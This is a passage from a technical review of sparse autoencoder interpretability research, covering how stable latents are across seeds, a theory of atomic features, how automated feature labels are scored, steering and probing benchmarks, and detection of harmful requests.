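Two training runs can learn different latents that represent the same activations equally well. For example, three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, can produce any point in it using at most two of them, with no negative strengths. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better, and which one training finds depends on the random seed. Each direction in one set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to the nearest in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared latents.

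The team confirmed this on artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues' work on curved concepts gives a related reason to expect runs to disagree, because different groups of latents can cover the same curve.

It is unclear how much this explains in GPT-2. By the team's measure, the unstable latents span the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which is not a small region. The team says its results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

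In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable latents nearly disappeared. Automated labels could still score highly, as in earlier tests on randomised models, so checking stability can reveal that a dictionary is meaningless even when its labels score well.

Since many latents recur, researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly retrained them. The resulting dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained about as much variance. But some of the selected latents became less stable during the retraining, which suggests that unstable directions help a little with reconstruction.

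### Whether more data helps

Training runs might also produce different features because they are too short. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The table covers two kinds of dictionary on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and gives the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard.

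| Activations | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | ReLU, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The reconstructions were close to those of the full-data dictionary much earlier, often at 25 million activations, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents have settled. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data will eventually make the dictionaries agree if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it, but researchers dispute whether either condition holds.

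Gerasimov and colleagues ran a longer experiment, varying the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that more data alone is not enough to eliminate them.

The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues may also overstate agreement. In two of their three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, which may explain why other researchers had found matching latents across its layers. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also attribute the stability reported for another design, the Archetypal autoencoder, to a shared starting point. Their own method fixes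 the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction at 1, which reduces the number of equivalent solutions that training can reach. It made independent runs on Gemma 2 2B more alike, though not identical.

### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this disagreement is compatible with there being one true set of features. Their theory's single postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, is that every representation is exactly a weighted sum of M fixed directions, called atoms. The weights are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The postulate also requires that a combination of up to 2K atoms never nearly cancels out. Two sets of weights with at most K non-zero entries each can differ in at most 2K entries, so this requirement guarantees that different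 sets of weights give different representations.

The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes every input exactly. It assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Then:

- A dictionary with the same number of entries and the same limit on active entries must be the atoms themselves, perhaps in another order.
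- No dictionary can manage with fewer than K active entries.
- Any dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

In the blue square example, nine latents with one active replace six with two active, which seems to break the second rule. This replacement works only because the colour and the shape each have a fixed strength. If their strengths can vary independently, the activations for blue squares fill part of a plane, and a single latent covers only one line in it. So the theorem depends heavily on richness, and real text is not rich in this sense because thousands of atoms have far too many combinations for them all to occur.

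Real dictionaries are also smaller than M and have some error. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible will contain a close match for atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must have the right limit K on active latents, and any two atoms must occur apart often enough. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

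Peng and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for only a few words. A single word for the pair saves space, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better once each appears alone often enough.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the atoms' frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, where m is the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

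The recovery principle does not directly cover atoms in a hierarchy, such as "pet" and "dog", because the second never occurs without the first. A third theorem shows that a large enough dictionary still has latents that activate on the right inputs for both atoms, although the latents' directions may differ from the atoms. The apparent contradiction with the work on absorption comes from different assumptions. In the "short" example, the latent for words starting with S could turn off because the two features always had equal strength, so subtracting the specific feature's strength from the general one's left zero. Peng and colleagues allow the specific feature to be stronger, so the same subtraction would sometimes give a negative strength, which a latent can't have.

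### Three predictions and their results

The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share many latents, for atoms that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features, so general latents that disappear through feature splitting should return.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

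The first prediction held well. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the team instead compared how strongly latents were active on the same texts, the figures were 60% and 66%.

For the second, they trained dictionaries on five collections of text, some with no datasets in common. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across collections. Principal components matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, since its directions are known to change with the data.

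For the third, they checked whether single latents could identify the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of generality. In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents this fell to 24%, because a separate latent was active on those words instead, and with 131,072 the figure was 95%. The dip disappeared when the team raised k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, so the splitting may have come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

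The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on Gemini with new seeds:

| Latents | Matched in a second run | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The right-hand column is not a clean trend, because the smallest dictionary had to match eight larger ones and the largest only two.

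### Which findings conflict

The seed results look contradictory mainly because some researchers emphasize the share of latents that recur across seeds and others emphasize the number. Paulo and Belrose wrote that autoencoders "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". In the Gemini dictionaries, the share also falls with size, but the number of recurring latents rises from 470 to 17,856. Both results are consistent with each run reliably finding the common features and filling the rest of the dictionary with rarer ones that depend on the seed. However, in the residual-stream dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of stable latents fell with size in Gemma 2 2B but rose in an early layer of GPT-2.

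Researchers disagree about what happens to latents as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues found that large dictionaries combine the units of small ones, while Peng and colleagues found that large dictionaries separate what small ones had mixed. Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary had one latent for "transform", Transformers films and electrical transformers, and their largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. The findings may differ because Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had roughly the same number of active latents at every size, about 35 to 44, while Peng and colleagues allowed more as the size increased. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, a large dictionary with too few active latents should combine atoms. Repeating the meta-latent experiment on large dictionaries with a higher L0 would help settle the question.

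Stability is also a poor guide to the right L0. Among TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 cut the share of stable latents from 62% to 50%, even though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that a low L0 mixes concepts. Errors can also be stable, because merging and absorption result from the loss and the data and can recur with any seed. The original ReLU autoencoder was the most stable design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, with almost no unstable latents, but it explained only 83% of the variance with about 62 latents active, compared with 89% for TopK with 64.

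For the same reason, persistent latents don't prove that atoms exist. Topics that are common in the training text could produce recurring latents even if the model's representation were not a sparse sum. Peng and colleagues also had no independent list of atoms, and used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins. An embedding model's single vector for a whole text may be organised quite differently from the residual stream of a model that generates text one token at a time. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

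Until such tests exist, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to treat a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations. They also recommend intervening on a latent to check that it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it supposedly controls and has no other effects. A latent that appears in only one run can still pass these checks.

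## 2025 to 2026: how good the explanations of features are

Most users of a dictionary know its latents only by their labels. Public collections now contain millions of latents, so language models write nearly all the labels and other language models score them. A label can be wrong even if its latent reappears in every training run, and it can still score well.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring needs too much compute for large dictionaries, because a language model has to predict a latent's strength on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. Their pipeline, which many later studies use, has three steps:

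1. They run the language model and the autoencoder on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short label.
3. A language model receives the label and new excerpts, and has to work out which excerpts match the latent's activity.

The third step has two main versions. In detection, the scorer sees plain excerpts and decides for each one whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. A typical test uses 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the latent's range of strengths, and 100 inactive ones, so guessing gets half of them right.

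Writing a million labels this way costs about $200. Scoring 100,000 of them with Llama costs about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. To check the scores, people rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 excerpts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. The same label can score well on one test and poorly on the other. For example, one latent is active mostly on "is", in sentences like "This is needed because", and has the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing because a marked "is" fits it well. It scores 0.43 on detection because it doesn't specify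 which of the many sentences with such verbs activate the latent.

### How a label can be wrong

Suppose a latent responds to any mention of a dog, and most strongly to police dogs. The table shows how four possible labels would score on 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts if the scorer applied each label perfectly. Precision is the share of excerpts fitting the label that are active, and recall is the share of active excerpts that fit it.

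| Label | Active excerpts that fit | Inactive excerpts that fit | Precision | Recall | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodles | 8 | 0 | 100% | 8% | 54% |
| Police dogs | 15, including the 10 strongest | 0 | 100% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Dogs | 98 | 0 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Animals | 98 | 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The label "poodles" is precise but misses most cases. "Police dogs" has the same fault, but it would still score 100% on a test that used only the 10 excerpts where the feature is most active and 10 where it is inactive.

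Labels written from the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly are often too narrow, like "police dogs". Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for which this method gave a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The label scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from excerpts across the whole range of activation strengths also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and scored 0.93. Sampling the whole range gave better scores on average, but it can also lead the labelling model to write a worse label. For a latent about food, it produced a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest excerpts scored 0.89.

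For a latent that activates on dogs, the label "animals" is too broad but scores almost as well as "dogs", because few random excerpts mention any animal. The difference in accuracy is large in ordinary text. If the latent is active in one excerpt in 1,000, and 2% of the others mention an animal, only about 5% of the excerpts that fit "animals" activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the inactive excerpts would be ones that activate latents with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours.

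### Latents that miss what their labels describe

Even the explanation "dogs" could mislead, because the latent might be active on only a tenth of mentions of dogs, as can happen with absorption. Detection scoring would rarely reveal this, since random inactive excerpts hardly ever mention dogs.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such gaps without labels, because a vague label could make a good latent look bad. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

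Most latents in a 1-million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

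To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with real excerpts that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real ones, and gave the same rating to 83% of real excerpts they hadn't seen before. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than the texts.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, both in Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma 2 and across seven autoencoder designs. Absorption would have this effect. However, Tian and colleagues tested only latents that were common enough to sample and still responded when the excerpts were cut short. That excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries and 51% in those with 65,000 latents, so the comparison leaves out most of the rare latents that large dictionaries add.

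### Labels based on a latent's effects

A label written from activating text may not describe what the latent does to the model's output. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in neurons in 2023. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mostly on text about business and financial competition, but makes words about war more likely. Neither description is enough alone, though they make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

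They tried two ways to label latents by their effects:

- They calculated from the decoder direction which tokens the latent raises or lowers most, as Bricken and colleagues had done, and gave those tokens to a language model.
- They fixed the latent at a high value on 32 random prompts, and gave a language model the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

Both methods of labeling a latent by its effects need far less compute than searching millions of tokens for text that activates it. To test the labels, a judge model received three sets of text, each generated while steering with a different latent, and picked the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. On residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating text and 55% to 57% of the time with labels based on effects. Combining both kinds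 of evidence raised this to about 66%.

Labels from activating text did better at predicting when a latent is active, but by less than one might expect. In that test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the first group activated the latent more strongly on average than the second. Only about 57% of the usual labels met this lenient standard.

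A latent's effects can also help to find text that activates it when it seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that the public website Neuronpedia listed as having no activity, and built up to 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it affects. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream, so many of these were not dead. However, most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, unlike ordinary writing.

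Some latents have no clear effect on particular tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether the ten tokens a latent promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning, and whether its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 dictionaries passed. That share depends on thresholds the researchers chose by inspection, but in 88–100% of comparisons, removing a latent that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a similar latent that had failed. The other latents may have a different role that a list of promoted tokens wouldn't reveal, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

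Paulo and colleagues also scored labels by how well they described a latent's effects on the model's output. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. One such latent makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it is hard to describe simply. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that the label describes the text that activates the latent when the latent's effects would be easier to describe.

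### Labels that list several concepts

Most pipelines give each latent a single label, which assumes that it represents one concept. A latent that mixes several, like the "transform" latent in Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionary, will get a label that is incomplete or too broad. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a method that can give each latent or neuron several labels. The method scores how well the labels describe the unit and, separately, how distinct the unit's concepts are. In the paper's benchmarks, its labels were more accurate than those from single-label methods.

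A longer list will fit more excerpts, which gives lists an advantage unrelated to accuracy. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for a label's length, although they believe shorter labels are generally more useful.

### Scores that change with the sample

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines whether a latent keeps its score when researchers repeat the test. It measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and 0 means the differences are noise.

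With a new random sample of excerpts from the same texts, this share was 0.18 for detection on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance, both for detection and for two of the other three measures. The figures could be low partly because many latents are about equally easy to describe. Even so, researchers who pick the highest-scoring latents for study may be choosing largely at random.

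Rewording the labels without changing their meaning had little effect on detection, where the share was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B. For fuzzing, the share was only about 0.25 on both models. This casts doubt on fuzzing, the measure that agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study.

Average scores over many latents are much steadier than scores for individual latents. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different collections of text. But the design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, so a small difference between the averages in two papers is weak evidence that one design is better.

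### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A steady average could still measure the wrong thing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
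- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread, in one variant keeping the vectors for individual tokens
- a control in which each token gets a fresh random vector every time it appears

For each layer they studied, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary with an expansion factor of 64, then scored 100 latents by fuzzing. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions scored similarly, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the small models.

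A random network can produce latents that are easy to label because text itself is sparse. Any given word is absent from most positions. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives another sum with the same strengths:

W(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions change, but an autoencoder can still find them, although the ReLU in each MLP block complicates this argument. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which explanation matters more. In the control, "dog" has a different vector each time it appears, so no direction can represent it.

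The later layers of the trained models had latents that activated most strongly on many different tokens, whereas most latents in the randomised models activated most strongly on only one or a few tokens, at every layer. As with Bricken and colleagues' scrambled one-layer model, a high average score can therefore come from latents that reveal nothing the model has learned.

### Autoencoders with random parts

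In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead limited what the autoencoder could learn. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, in three restricted versions:

- **Fixed decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Nearly fixed decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but only within 37° of its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
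- **Fixed encoder:** the encoder rows keep their random values, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

Their main results compare a fully trained autoencoder with a restricted one, usually the version with the nearly fixed decoder:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability (detection) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing: detecting a known concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
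| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the editing test, the researchers replace some latents' strengths on "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because the nearly fixed decoder can still learn a lot. A decoder direction that has moved as far as allowed has the form 0.8d₀ + 0.6u, where d₀ is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to d₀. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random one. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction, and its encoder row is unconstrained.

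The stricter versions did worse on most tests. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder, and editing scores fell to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The exception was probing, where at a slightly higher L0 the fixed decoder matched full training at 0.70 and the fixed encoder scored 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

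### A test with known features

The same team also tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs well has found the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered three. The team suggests that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

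Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder still, because the features in their test occur independently. But the small number of dimensions makes the test harder than the real task in one respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the overlaps are so large that dozens of inactive features look as strong as a typical active one. With 100 random directions active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, there would rarely be one such false reading. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most features, but the recovery rates may not carry over to language models.

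### What a good score can prove

A dictionary of the model's own concepts should do well on these tests, but dictionaries for untrained models and dictionaries with partly random directions can also do well on many of them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the concepts the model uses. It may still have found some, and neither team claims otherwise. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may give dictionaries more information than random ones do, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

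Other evidence supports the opposite view. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, latents from an untrained autoencoder scored about 0.55, far below those from a trained one. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models in which dictionaries captured much more of the game's structure in trained models than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability across seeds also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one.

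### Do the scores measure polysemanticity?

Mencattini and colleagues tested whether automated scores can at least show which dictionaries have cleaner latents. They used their theorem that limiting polysemanticity can't improve the best available trade-off between L0 and error. They took pairs of public dictionaries in which one was at least as good on both L0 and error, and better on one of them, and reasoned that this dictionary should be the more polysemantic. The table shows how often each of four measures gave the opposite ranking for TopK dictionaries on Gemma. A random measure would do so half the time.

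| Measure | Pairs in the wrong order | Rank correlation with the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | −0.68 |
| Removing unwanted knowledge | 76% | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 0.21 |
| Probing with a few latents | 35% | 0.19 |

Automated interpretability, the measure that takes the most compute, did worst. The next-worst measures, which take less, did only slightly better than chance. Every measure except splitting tended to rank ReLU dictionaries in the wrong order.

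However, the theorem concerns only the best possible dictionary under given limits. A real dictionary can be worse than another on L0, error and polysemanticity at once. TopK dictionaries of the same size usually trade L0 against error, so most of the pairs probably compare a wider dictionary with a narrower one. Wider dictionaries tend to get higher interpretability scores, as Paulo and colleagues also found. If their latents really are less polysemantic, automated interpretability would fail this test because its scores were correct. Mencattini and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition, not a direct measurement of interpretability.

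### Checking latents against human annotations

One way to avoid these problems is to start from concepts that people have already marked in the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pictures with annotations such as "striped belly" for birds. For each concept, they searched for a small group of latents that together are active on the pictures annotated with it. They then made pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected.

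Klotz and colleagues' two measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and none of the existing measures they tried did. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their latents often responded less reliably when an attribute changed, so the researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. The method can test only concepts that someone has annotated.

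## 2025 to 2026: tests against simpler methods, and use in finding unknown concepts

Researchers can also test a dictionary on a practical task, such as spotting harmful requests or changing what a model writes. They can do this without knowing the model's true features, but they need a fair comparison with simpler methods, which can often do the same job. In early 2025, several teams published such comparisons, and dictionaries did worse than the simpler methods in most of them.

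### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope latents and collected 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. Some texts were deliberately hard because they used a related word in a different sense. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

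In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

which is 1.2 for ratings of 2, 1 and 1, and zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

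| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Latent whose label is the concept | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Latent that best fits the training examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
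| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not tested |

Prompting did best in the steering test by a wide margin. The difference between two average activations also steered better than a sparse autoencoder latent did. A linear probe's direction steered worse than a latent, although probes were among the best at detecting concepts.

The two rows for latents suggest that bad labels caused much of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training examples rather than its label, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, which is still only about as good as counting words. They acknowledged that the public labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The labels also defined the concepts, so a latent with a wrong label was tested on something it had never responded to. Choosing latents by example did not help with steering, so a latent that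 detects a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the steering results on the choice of latents. They gave each latent an output score. First they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. Then they ran the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with and without a strong push along that direction, and calculated

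output score = (1 − r/V)p with the push − (1 − r/V)p without it

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation needs no examples of the concept.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" but has an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Latents that reflect the input were common in early layers, latents that drive the output were common in later ones, and few did both.

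On AxBench, dropping latents with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers and prompting about 1.07. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the 0.19 and 0.14 published by Wu and colleagues. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than those, which they suggest could be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, while the scores for the other methods cover the full list of concepts.

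Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted whether the post had the tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a lenient output-score test.

With these labels, steering did about as well as LoRA on several forums. Prompting still did better than steering, and it also improved, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so latents that matched a tag well usually steered towards it too. This is good evidence that Gemma Scope contains latents that both detect and produce a topic. It is weaker evidence that the dictionary has such a latent for every topic a user might want, since the researchers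 kept only the best matches.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to work about equally well, possibly because of feature splitting.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect steering with latents to replace prompting in products, because it works by doing "controlled damage" to the model. They see it mainly as a way for researchers to check that a latent's label is right.

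### Probes on 113 datasets

Steering is a hard test for dictionaries because they compete with prompting, and chat models have been trained to follow prompts. Detecting concepts with little or poor data looked more promising. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. To test the autoencoders, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the activation itself,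 including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Trying many methods on many datasets will produce some wins by luck. To avoid counting these, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested it on new data. They did this both with and without the dictionary method among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the dictionary method did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it made the average result on new data slightly worse.

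They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They gave up to half the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test data, for instance by translating the texts or altering the names in them.

Adding the dictionary brought no average gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, so a dictionary probe was compared directly with logistic regression. It did worse on average in both conditions.

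One failure has a clear cause. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase. Someone who had read only the label would have expected the latent to work in French too. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task helped in two of three cases, but recovered only a small part of the loss.

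Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes won rose from 2% to 20%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way of combining tokens too, and the share fell to 9%. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe a pattern in which early results for dictionaries looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once they had worked equally hard on the alternatives.

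### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar test on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of these requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick a model into complying. The training data also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words are in a dangerous instruction. To test on unfamiliar data, the team used other collections of requests, new jailbreaks and new types of harmless requests that looked harmful.

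A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new examples of the same type, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations closed only about half the gap.

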